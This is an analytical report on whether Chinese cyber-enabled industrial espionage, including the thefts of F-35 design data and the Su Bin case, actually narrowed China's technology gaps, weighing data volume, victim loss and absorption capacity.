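# Whether cyber-enabled industrial espionage let China close technology gaps

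## What was stolen, and how could one tell whether it mattered?

Cyber-enabled industrial espionage means breaking into computers to copy technical or commercial secrets for the benefit of a state or its companies. Since the early 2000s, American officials and security firms have traced many such intrusions to Chinese army units, the Ministry of State Security (MSS, the country's main civilian spy agency) and private companies working for both. The victims include defence contractors, oil companies, airlines and software firms. Over the same period, China narrowed many of its technology gaps with the United States. A technology gap is the distance, in years or in performance, between what a leader and a follower can build. People who have studied the evidence closely disagree about how far the espionage caused these gaps to narrow, partly because they are often measuring different things.

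A count of Chinese hacks can't be used as a count of industrial thefts, because it also includes political and military spying. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, defines cyberespionage as getting into a computer system without its owner's permission to collect intelligence, whether the motive is economic, political or military. Political spying uses the same methods as industrial spying and often the same staff. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of the hacking group APT31, the Hubei arm of China's Ministry of State Security created a front company in Wuhan in about 2010. The ministry was after both politicians who criticised Beijing and intellectual property that Chinese firms could use.

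Insiders can also steal secrets without hacking. Xiaorong You, a principal engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed her computer screen to get around the company's security, as part of a scheme to take the secrets of food-packaging coatings to a Chinese manufacturer. The coatings had cost about $120 million to develop. A jury convicted her in 2021. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a Washington think tank report that describes her case, also gives an early example of what American officials call forced technology transfer, where a government requires foreign companies to share know-how in order to enter its market. In return for buying planes from the aircraft maker McDonnell, China demanded that Chinese factories build increasingly large parts of them. New Chinese fighters then began to have better fuselages.

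China also acquired much technology openly. Matt Brazil (2025), in *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, recalls that the Carter administration supplied China with radar systems and transport aircraft, and the Reagan administration with torpedoes. He also describes smuggling, false paperwork about the final customer, and the recruitment of experts. By 2003 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had hired away 100 employees of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, which sued it twice over trade secrets. A Chinese chip or engine may owe something to all of these routes, so one can credit it to hacking only after ruling out suppliers, licences and hired engineers as the source.

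### The campaigns, 2003 to 2026

*Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), a case list from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), records that Chinese hackers took data on nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft from the naval weapons station at China Lake in 2003. Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American and British defence networks, began the same year and lasted until 2006. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022), Adam Kozy, formerly of the FBI, names the Third Department of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), its signals-intelligence arm, as the earliest and keenest user of hacking for espionage. Kozy believes that Chinese leaders had come to see hacking as a way to close technology gaps that would otherwise take years of research and billions of dollars, though this is evidence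 of their hopes rather than of the results.

Campaigns multiplied in the second half of the decade. Intruders copied design data on the F-35 fighter. From 2008, a campaign that the security firm McAfee named Night Dragon searched American oil companies' systems for bid figures and the sites of future operations, though ITIF notes that the Chinese state's exact role was unknown. In 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had taken some of its source code in an operation that also hit several dozen other corporations. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a group it called APT1 to the Chinese army's Unit 61398, and a year later American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

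The year 2015 is a rough dividing line. The breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's staff records, came to light; Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would support hacking for commercial advantage; and Xi announced a reorganisation of the army, including its hackers. Kozy argues that the MSS then took over from the army as the lead agency for economic espionage. Its contractors did not have to live in military dormitories or pass physical training, the state could disown them, and the ministry learned early of the software flaws that Chinese researchers were finding. But the ministry's work had begun years earlier. By Kozy's own timeline, MSS contractors in Nanjing were preparing a campaign connected with the C919, China's airliner, as early as 2010, and American prosecutors date the hacking by the ministry's Hainan branch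 from 2011.

Hacking has since become a commercial business. A second indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice describes a large network of private companies that broke into computers for the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, while hiding the ministries' role. CyberScoop reported that one of these companies, i-Soon, made tens of millions of dollars selling stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. Individual operations also grew larger. In early 2021 a group that the United States and its allies later tied to the MSS exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Within days intruders had broken into the systems of at least 30,000 victims in the United States and perhaps 250,000 worldwide, according to estimates collected by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Some of these intruders were criminals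 with no link to the original group.

In August 2026 American authorities seized web domains belonging to QTFY, a hacking group inside a private company in Nanjing. Tom Uren reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026) that the group's customers included the Ministry of State Security and the army, and that it had worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Justice Department named NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate among the group's "targets", a word that covers both failed and successful attempts.

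Reports in the autumn of 2026 covered both industrial and political targets. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Jonathan Greig, 2026) described Chinese groups targeting AI companies and AI policy experts. One group approached the experts under the names of well-known economists and a former White House official. In December The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers linked to China had most likely broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture with the help of an open-source AI tool, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) identified the CIA system as an unclassified one for analysing public information and the FBI system as its National Crime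 Information Center. A breach like that may matter a great deal, but it does not provide the knowledge needed to build industrial technology such as a jet engine.

### China's denials and counter-charges

Beijing routinely denies the accusations. After the QTFY seizures, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that the American statement lacked factual evidence and called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

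For years China seldom backed this up with particular cases, though that has changed somewhat. In September 2022 its national computer-virus centre accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which sets the country's standard time. It alleged that the NSA got in through staff members' mobile phones in 2022 and later used 42 kinds of cyber weapon against the centre's networks (Fortune, 2025). An NSA official would neither confirm nor deny the allegation, according to *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025).

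These counter-charges have some basis. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed American agencies hacking Chinese targets, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay points out in the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015) that such spying can help American firms indirectly, for instance by informing trade negotiations. Washington replies that states may spy on one another but should not steal on behalf of their companies. Either way, American hacking is not evidence that Chinese hacking did not happen. A bigger weakness in the American case is that most of the people charged live in China, out of reach of American courts, so few of the indictments have been challenged by a defence lawyer.

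Who ordered the thefts matters less for technology gaps than where the files went afterwards, which the indictments cover in much less detail.

### Volume, loss and gain

People arguing about Chinese hacking tend to confuse three quantities. Volume is how much the thieves copied. Loss is what the theft cost the victim in sales, research or repairs. Gain is what the thief can do that it could not do before the theft, and only gain can narrow a technology gap.

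The amount of data stolen, the owner's loss and the thief's technological gain can differ widely. An oil company's bid may be a single page, but its theft may lose the company a very large contract and win it for a rival the same week. A CSIS study summarised by Intellectual Property Watch (2013) points out that thieves can use exploration or negotiation data immediately. The bid does not, however, teach the rival to drill a better well. A full set of engine drawings is an enormous volume of data, but the owner still has the drawings and may feel no effect for years. The thief gains only if its engineers can use them to build an engine. This requires absorption, the process of turning acquired information into the ability to design, make and maintain a working product. The Belfer Center brief was sceptical in 2015 about China's absorption, arguing that the country struggled to gain a competitive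 advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally, let alone from petabytes of stolen files.

Most of the careful studies so far measure victims' losses, and their results conflict. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, find that revenue and research spending at American firms targeted by espionage fall by roughly 40 percent within five years. Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, studied listed companies that American prosecutors had named as victims of trade-secret crimes and found small losses. Even if the larger figure is right, it doesn't measure how much any Chinese firm gained, because the lost customers may have gone to a Korean or German competitor, and the victim may have cut its research because it no longer trusted itself to keep a secret.

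Gains also take different forms, which call for different evidence. A military gain would be a weapon that arrives sooner or performs better than it otherwise would, or a defence designed around the weak points of an American weapon. A commercial gain should be visible in a company's products, costs or market share. An intelligence gain doesn't require manufacturing anything. A spy agency can use a list of government employees the day it arrives, provided someone can search it, but the list doesn't close a technology gap.

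### What would have happened anyway

Judging whether a theft mattered means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Suppose China fields an engine in 2020 after stealing the technology. The theft saved six years if its engineers would otherwise have fielded the engine in 2026, but only one if they would have done so in 2021. The 2020 date is on record, so the dispute is about when China would have fielded the engine on its own.

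Without the stolen files, Chinese engineers would have bought a licence, hired a foreign specialist or run more tests, so the fair comparison is between the theft and the best of these alternatives. Where a licence was on sale, the theft may have saved China no more than the fee.

Timing is poor evidence that a theft mattered, though many accounts rely on it. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that hackers linked to the PLA had access to the systems of Nortel, the Canadian telecoms company, for nearly a decade and took research plans and engineering designs. In this account, Huawei rose from a marginal player to a global leader "during that exact period", and Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009. All of that can be true without the hacking having caused Huawei's rise or Nortel's bankruptcy. Nortel also went through the telecoms crash of 2001 and an accounting scandal. To establish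 causation, one would want to know whether Huawei ever received the files, which of its products changed as a result, and how it would have fared on low prices and a vast home market alone.

There is a more general reason to distrust timing as evidence that theft mattered. ITIF observes that the companies China targets often work in fields where Beijing is already trying to build its own capacity. China also spends money and recruits people in those fields, so one would expect its progress to follow its thefts even if no one read the stolen files.

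Kao and Tadepalli make a better comparison, between firms that spies robbed and firms that spies tried to rob but failed. Both groups had something worth stealing, but only the robbed firms declined, which is decent evidence that the theft itself did the damage. It is much harder to test in the same way whether Chinese firms gained, because that would require a group of Chinese firms that were about to receive stolen files but, by accident, did not.

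### The thefts nobody saw

Everything known about these campaigns comes from those that someone detected and made public. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS has counted 90 Chinese cyber-espionage campaigns since 2000, according to SpaceWar. CSIS warns that its list varies with public reporting, which increased after 2007 as the problem drew more attention and the American government became more willing to name China. Some of the apparent growth in hacking therefore reflects increased reporting.

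Victims often do not know they have been hacked. David Shedd (2026), testifying before a House committee, quoted the former attorney general Eric Holder's remark that companies divide into those that know they have been compromised and those that don't. Firms that find out have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure may alarm investors and customers. Kelli Vanderlee (2022), in *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, reported that Chinese groups had grown steadily stealthier since 2016. One network of hijacked devices, which Uren calls Raptor Train, ran for more than four years before American authorities broke it up in 2024. A fall in detected intrusions is therefore hard to interpret. When one security firm's tally of Chinese intrusions dropped from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by mid-2016, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cautioned that the hackers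 might simply have become harder to see.

The missing cases certainly mean that the known volume of theft is too low, but they could bias estimates of gain in either direction. Thefts that lead to a lookalike aircraft get attention and the many that lead to nothing do not, so the famous cases may overstate how much a theft usually yields. But if a stolen test report led a Chinese design team to drop a bad idea two years early, that gain would not be visible to outsiders.

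## Why is stolen technical data hard to turn into a working product?

Many people handle a stolen file before it becomes part of a product, and it can lose its value at any point along the way. In *From Exploitation to Innovation*, Lindsay and Cheung (2015) divided this process into acquisition of the data, absorption, and application, which means using the absorbed knowledge to beat a competitor. They doubted that China's hacking, though impressive, gave it much strategic advantage, and thought relying on it too heavily might even hold Chinese industry back.

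### From the hacked server to the market

Hackers are seldom turbine engineers, so somebody has to tell them which of a contractor's thousands of folders holds the data that a Chinese design bureau lacks. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development*, explains that defence research organisations supply lists of what to collect. Outsiders know little about how this works, but he expects that requests pass up through the separate hierarchies of the defence industry and the army before they reach a collector. They could easily arrive late or garbled. Hackers also take what they can reach, which may be half a set of drawings or a version that the designers have since dropped.

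Stolen data also has to be analysed and passed to people who can use it. The Belfer Center brief lists information overload and compartmentalised bureaucracy among the things that stop China from absorbing what it steals. According to a 2006 assessment cited by Cheung, China had around 400 centres, with about 50,000 staff, for analysing and distributing technical information. But most of the foreign material they handle comes from open publications, and he thinks that only the military centres are likely to see what army intelligence collects. A civilian factory could therefore struggle for years with a problem whose solution is already stored at an army institute. Agencies that compete for money and favour have little reason to fix this.

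Engineers who do get the files can misread them. A drawing gives a tolerance, the permitted error in a dimension, but not the designers' reason for choosing it. Without that reason, a team may ruin the part by loosening the tolerance to suit its own machines, or spend a year trying to achieve precision needed only for a feature of the American aircraft that its own lacks. The drawing may also call for an alloy that only two firms in the world make. If neither will sell it, the thief has to develop a new supplier before making the part.

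Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, distinguish the ability to find and understand outside knowledge from the ability to produce something with it. By their account, China was reasonably good at the first and bad at the second from the 1950s to the 1990s. In their clearest example, which involved no theft, the Xian Aero-Engine Company agreed in 1975 to build the Rolls-Royce Spey Mk 202, a jet engine that powered British Phantom fighters, under licence. The company also acquired sophisticated lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training, none of which stolen files could have provided. Chinese industry still took nearly three decades to turn the Spey into an engine of its own, the Qinling II, which is longer than Western or Russian firms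 take to develop a new generation of military engine. The case shows that drawings are of little use to a factory that can't yet work to them, but it is a bad guide to how long the same job would take today, because China in 1975 was far poorer and more isolated than it is now.

A product built from stolen data can work and still fail, because the owner of the original design has kept improving it. A perfect copy of a 2007 design that reaches customers in 2020 has to compete with 2020 models. A company also needs buyers who trust it to supply spare parts, and an air force needs pilots and tactics that suit the aircraft.

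### Complexity and tacit knowledge

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, make the fullest case that copying weapons has become harder over time. They dispute the assumption of some international relations scholars that latecomers have an easier task because they can avoid the pioneer's research costs and failed attempts. They argue that a latecomer has this advantage only if it needs little specialised industry to use foreign designs and the pioneer's know-how spreads quickly. Both conditions held for the great powers around 1900, but they think neither holds now because weapons have become so complicated.

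A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s had 300,000. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 carried about 1,000 lines of software, compared with 5.6 million in the F-35. Each component can interfere with others, and *n* components form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 45,000 pairs for 300 components and about 45 billion for 300,000. This growth is quadratic, not exponential as Gilli and Gilli describe it. Most of these pairs never affect each other, and engineers divide an aircraft into subsystems to manage the rest. But the subsystems of a modern fighter are so interdependent that, according to Gilli and Gilli, someone who takes one apart to copy it may not be able to work out what each piece is for.

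Copying a stealth aircraft takes a large and specialized industrial base. Earlier military aircraft could draw on civilian manufacturing. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, and in the Second World War, American industry built heavy bombers with methods it had used for Cadillacs. Stealth has no comparable civilian counterpart. Three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch are enough to spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar, and car factories have no reason to work to that standard.

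Soviet shipyards had a similar difficulty. Gilli and Gilli recount that John Walker's spy ring helped Moscow learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them. Moscow overcame this in the early 1980s by buying better machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, in breach of Western export rules.

Tacit knowledge is harder to buy. It is know-how that people and organisations have but that is not written in any file that could be stolen. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Someone with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one version of a part will be easier to make than another, without being able to say exactly why. Designers learn much of what they know through tinkering that nobody writes up properly, and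 even a complete set of drawings omits details that the original team took for granted.

The United States has struggled to reproduce its own military technology. In the 1980s it made a material codenamed Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, and later tried repeatedly to make more. Few records of the process existed, and almost everyone who knew it had left. Succeeding took ten years and more than $90 million. Better records might have made the work easier, so the difficulty can't be attributed to lost tacit knowledge alone. The F-22 stealth fighter is clearer evidence, because its maker still had the designs. In 2017, six years after production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion before any aircraft were built, equal to a quarter of the cost of procuring 194 of them. The United States no longer had a running production line with its tools, suppliers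 and trained workers, and a thief who steals the designs lacks these too.

No single person holds all of this knowledge either. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, thought the company's first stealth aircraft, the F-117, had such an unaerodynamic shape that it would never fly. It flew thanks to flight-control software that drew on more than twenty years of work by other specialists. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. Gilli and Gilli argue that if one of them defected, China would get only a fraction of what it needed.

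This part of the argument seems weaker than the rest, because China has combined hacking with hiring, and people take tacit knowledge with them when they move across borders. Gilli and Gilli themselves describe Russian experts teaching Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter. One defector may bring very little, but a hundred former colleagues who are used to working together could bring a great deal, particularly if they have the stolen drawings.

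### Germany's answer to the Dreadnought

To test their theory, Gilli and Gilli compare two latecomers a century apart. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a turbine-driven battleship armed with big guns. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made all earlier designs obsolete. Germany seemed badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of real experience in building them. Its navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun ship since 1903, but German yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support, and he had also obstructed turbine research.

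Germany nevertheless matched the British design within three to five years. By 1910–11 even German firms with no foreign partner were making modern turbines. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as strong as a British company's eight-inch plate, and the chemical industry helped develop better propellant for the guns. The two fleets' gunnery was almost equally accurate at Jutland in 1916, where 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, according to Gilli and Gilli.

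Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20, China's attempt to match the F-22, was still inferior two decades after the programme began. China had advantages that ought to have made the task easier. Its economy grew by about 3,100 percent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Most of the world's big aerospace firms had set up in the country, and Chinese hackers had accessed some fifty terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters.

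Two cases are too few to settle the question, and Germany may have been better equipped to copy foreign technology than China was. In 1906 Germany had some of the best steel and chemical firms in the world, while China in the late 1990s had made combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli's best answer to this objection is Japan, which led the world in much high technology in the 1980s and 1990s and had direct American help with its F-2 fighter. The F-2 turned out no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much to produce.

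The argument about timing in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" is less convincing. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service, which the paper treats as a sign that imitation saved China little time. But China's aircraft industry started far behind America's. If it made more progress in the same number of years, some form of foreign help may have saved it a lot of time.

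### Stolen data that needs little absorbing

In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), Lindsay doubted how well China could absorb stolen technology. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel of the NSA, replied in *Response to Jon Lindsay* (2015). He agreed that a thief needs know-how as well as a recipe, and noted that China still could not produce a jet engine despite having plenty of American and Russian ones to study. But he objected to the conclusions Lindsay drew, and denied that theft was therefore a minor matter for its victims. He argued that a thief can use some information with little absorption, including exploration data, negotiating strategies and materials-testing research.

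The materials research matters most for technology gaps. If a stolen report records that a certain alloy cracked after 500 hours at a certain temperature, any competent metallurgist can understand the result and skip the 500-hour test. Brenner added that Chinese thieves had no trouble absorbing stolen solar power secrets and entering Western markets. His source is an American indictment, which shows that prosecutors alleged a theft but is rather weak evidence of what the solar firms did with the files.

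Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread, started from a different view of the technology. In earlier work, which Gilli and Gilli quote, he wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and warned that weapons could become increasingly "lootable" as they drew more on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli in the journal that had published their article. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019) contains both the response and Gilli and Gilli's reply.

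Horowitz's earlier position and Gilli and Gilli's article differ largely on how much of a weapon a country can make with civilian skills. A country that makes phones already has most of what it needs to copy a small drone built from cameras, radio chips and batteries. Gilli and Gilli answer that stealth and data fusion (combining what many sensors detect into one picture) often have no commercial use, so success in consumer electronics does little to prepare a country to build them. They also expect drones to approach manned aircraft in complexity. In a brief for the NATO Defense College, they single out ships and aircraft meant to fight a capable enemy as especially demanding. But they accept that some weapons, such as missiles, are comparatively cheap and unsophisticated. By their reasoning, a thief should get more from the files of a simple missile than from those of a stealth fighter.

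A copy can also be useful without being as good as the original. James Lewis testified in 2014, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, that most Chinese weapons were not yet as good as the best Western ones but were good enough for many buyers and much cheaper. He credited sustained research spending, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage". Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, a review of Lindsay's article, suggested that China might challenge the United States by asymmetric means without catching up. Gilli and Gilli's standard for success is matching the F-22, but a fighter that falls short of that could still narrow the technology gap if it is far better than the one it replaces.

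### Absorption as a capacity that grows

The Chinese government has worked hard on the weakness Lindsay described. *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, edited by William Hannas and Didi Kirsten Tatlow, credits the country with a "remarkable ability to adapt, apply, and improve technology", while it looks abroad for new ideas. That ability took decades to build. Cheung and colleagues report that the authorities became serious about absorbing foreign technology only at the end of the 1990s, and that spending on it picked up from the early to mid-2000s. As late as 2007, Long Guoqiang, a senior government researcher, complained that China emphasised bringing technology in and neglected absorbing it.

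China's official process for using foreign technology has four steps: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate. A state institute or company obtains a technology by purchase, partnership or theft. Analysts study it and pass on what they learn. Engineers then combine it with Chinese components and methods, and a factory produces a variant that China can call its own. Cheung lists institutions that the state set up for the third step, including national engineering research centres, key laboratories, technology centres inside companies and an agency for recruiting foreign experts. In 2014 he judged that foreign technology and skilled imitation had allowed important parts of the defence industry to catch up in one to two generations since the 1990s. Much of the help came from the former Soviet Union, whose factories and scientists became accessible after it collapsed. Precision manufacturing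 was still a major bottleneck.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, went further in *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022). It found that the Chinese army put most of its technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere, and it credited this strategy with most of the army's current strength. MITRE counted purchases, reverse engineering and the blending of civilian and military industry along with theft, so the report supports the idea that China absorbs outside technology well but doesn't show how much hacking contributed.

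Engineers build the capacity to turn stolen data into a working product partly by trying to copy things and failing. A team that spends ten years on an engine that never works has still trained metallurgists, bought furnaces and learned which suppliers it can't trust. So a theft in 2009 might produce nothing usable at the time and still help with a different engine in 2022. An analyst in 2012 would call that theft a failure, and one in 2022 might not connect it with the later engine.

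For the same reason, the 2015 and 2019 judgments about how well China absorbs foreign technology may no longer hold. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) called China a successful "fast follower" that now led in several technologies. A country that leads in some fields has laboratories and workers that can make sense of stolen files in others. More recently, Arena's *Stealing Like a State*, citing a December 2025 Reuters report, describes a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that Chinese engineers assembled in a secret facility in Shenzhen. These machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, print the finest patterns on chips. The engineers used parts salvaged from older ASML machines, so China had evidently not yet replaced all of ASML's suppliers. But assembling even a prototype takes a good deal of the systems-integration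 skill that Gilli and Gilli consider hardest to acquire.

### How many years could stolen design files save?

The closest thing to an official estimate concerns the Soviet Union. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) described a massive Soviet campaign to obtain Western technology, legally and illegally, for military projects. According to Cheung and colleagues, who attribute the assessment to the CIA, it concluded that stolen technology could shorten a weapon's research and development by up to two years if the project was well advanced, and by up to five if it was at an early stage. These upper limits come from a government that was trying to stop the trade. Soviet industry was also falling further behind the West in these years, so time saved on individual projects does not necessarily close a gap.

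An example with invented figures shows why the savings have limits. Suppose a country needs 15 years to develop a fighter on its own, and on the first day its hackers steal a complete set of design files for a foreign fighter, but nothing else.

| Stage | Years without theft | Years with theft, files used well | Years with theft, files used badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Materials and tooling | 4 | 4 | 4 |
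| Testing | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Production | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 14 |

A team that uses the files well saves four years in total. It still needs a year to understand the design and adapt it to its own engines and weapons, but testing takes a year less because the original designers have already eliminated some bad ideas. Materials and tooling take as long as before, since the team can't learn how to cast a turbine blade from its specifications. A team that uses the files badly saves one year in total. It finishes the design early but copies features it doesn't understand, then spends an extra year of testing finding out what is wrong with them.

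The table overstates the time saved because it assumes that each stage ends before the next begins, whereas stages overlap in real programmes. Suppose that work on the engine starts on the first day and takes eight years, and that testing can't begin without it. The well-run team now has its airframe design ready years early but must wait for the engine. Testing starts in year eight, just as it would have without the theft, and the saving falls from four years to one. If the hackers had stolen the engine maker's casting records and test results instead, they might have saved more time with far fewer files.

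As a country's absorptive capacity grows, it can use more of what it steals, but it eventually has less to gain from stealing. In the example of the four-year design stage, a weak industry might use a quarter of the stolen files and save one year, while a stronger one might use three quarters and save three. But an industry that can design its own fighter in a year can save at most a year by stealing a design. One country can be at all of these levels at once in different technologies, even within a single aircraft. When Cheung described the C919 airliner in 2014, Chinese firms were building the fuselage and other less advanced parts, while Western companies were supplying the engines and avionics.

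## Did the F-35 theft give China a comparable fighter?

The F-35 is a single-engined stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and many of its allies. Its shape and coatings reflect so little radar energy that enemy radar detects it only at short range. American officials first discussed the theft of its design data in 2009, when most people still called it the Joint Strike Fighter. China has since developed two stealth fighters, the J-20 and the J-35. The stolen files probably saved Chinese designers some work, but China had started the J-20 about a decade before the theft. China's hardest problem since then has been making engines, which requires far more than design drawings.

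### What the hackers took

*Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009) summarises the first detailed report, in The Wall Street Journal, that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35. Ranum (2009), in *AfterBites*, put the figure at tens of terabytes, so even the volume is uncertain. According to Ranum, the break-ins started in 2007 and continued into 2008, and the thieves encrypted what they copied, so investigators struggled to tell exactly what they had taken. Officials reportedly traced the hackers to China, though Discover noted that attackers can disguise their route.

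Firmer evidence came in January 2015, when Der Spiegel published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. One of them, indexed by EFF as *BYZANTINE HADES* (2015), concerns a family of Chinese intrusions that American investigators called by that name. The investigators traced these intrusions to a unit of the Chinese army, according to The Diplomat (2015). The stolen F-35 material included the number and types of modules in the radar, engine schematics, methods for cooling exhaust gases, treatments for leading and trailing edges, and maps of how the aircraft's rear deck heats up. According to The Register (2015), the Pentagon's Defense Science Board had already concluded that cyber attacks had compromised F-35 design information.

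Accounts of the theft often exaggerate it in two ways. The NSA's figure of 50 terabytes covered all the stolen data, including data on the B-2 bomber, the F-22 and a space-based laser, according to the Washington Free Beacon, but some accounts apply it to the F-35 alone. Others, such as Fortune (2017), describe the stolen data as top secret, a label that applied to the NSA presentation about the theft but not necessarily to the stolen files. The South China Morning Post reports that the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin had said the hackers got no classified information, and that China dismissed the whole accusation as groundless. In a 2015 statement to Reuters, carried by The Washington Times (2015), the F-35 programme office said that Der Spiegel's documents showed only unclassified data.

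The theft and the denial can both be true. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* points out that a hostile government can obtain files through a breach without any of them being classified. A contractor's unclassified network might hold thousands of part drawings, supplier lists and test schedules. According to HITB's *Hackers Break Into Pentagon's Fighter Jet Project* (2009), the most sensitive files were on computers with no internet connection. Officials have never published a list of those files, but they probably include the aircraft's exact radar signature, the formulas for its coatings and the core of its mission software. Because the thieves encrypted what they took, confidence that they missed this material rests mainly on where the Pentagon kept it rather than on a complete inventory of what left the network.

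In 2017 Australia disclosed a later theft of export-controlled F-35 files. Fortune reported that Australian officials had not identified a culprit, although the intruder used China Chopper, a hacking tool that Chinese groups favour. Other hackers can use the same tool, so this is weak evidence of who did it.

### The Su Bin case

The case of Su Bin, a China-based aviation businessman, shows much more clearly how the thieves chose files. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China, from October 2008 to March 2014, to break into American computer networks, including Boeing's. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’*, Su emailed his partners advice on which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them broke in and sent back lists of the folders he could reach. Su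 marked the ones worth stealing, then translated some of the contents into Chinese.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*, on Su's 46-month sentence, identifies his partners as Chinese military officers and refers to hackers from China's air force. The conspirators wrote reports on the value of the stolen data and addressed them to the General Staff's Second Department, which handled military intelligence. No public evidence shows which design bureau received the files or what its engineers did with them. Su admitted that he wanted to sell the data, which gave him a reason to exaggerate its value in the reports.

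The Justice Department named the C-17, Boeing's large military transport, and "certain fighter jets". The Washington Times (2016) identified the fighters as the F-22 and the F-35 and put the total number of stolen files in the hundreds of thousands. China also had human sources. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*, Yu Long, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, admitted taking military programme documents from United Technologies to China. The company then owned Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engines for both the F-22 and the F-35.

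### Three aircraft that look American

Commentators have linked the thefts to three Chinese aircraft.

| Chinese aircraft | First flight | In service | American aircraft it resembles | Obvious difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 | January 2011 | 2017 | F-22, and F-35 in some details | Small extra wings near the nose |
| J-31, later J-35 | October 2012 | About 2025 | F-35 | Two engines instead of one |
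| Y-20 | January 2013 | 2016 | C-17 | Russian engines at first |

A Chinese fighter's resemblance to the F-35 is weak evidence that it was copied or that it performs as well. The physics of radar leads any designer who wants to deflect it to slant the sides of the fuselage, align the edges of the wings and tail, and carry the weapons inside. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, add that nobody can judge an aircraft's radar signature by eye, apart from obvious mistakes, and that photographs don't show the sensors, software or data fusion. Iran once displayed a "copy" of a captured American drone that had no landing gear.

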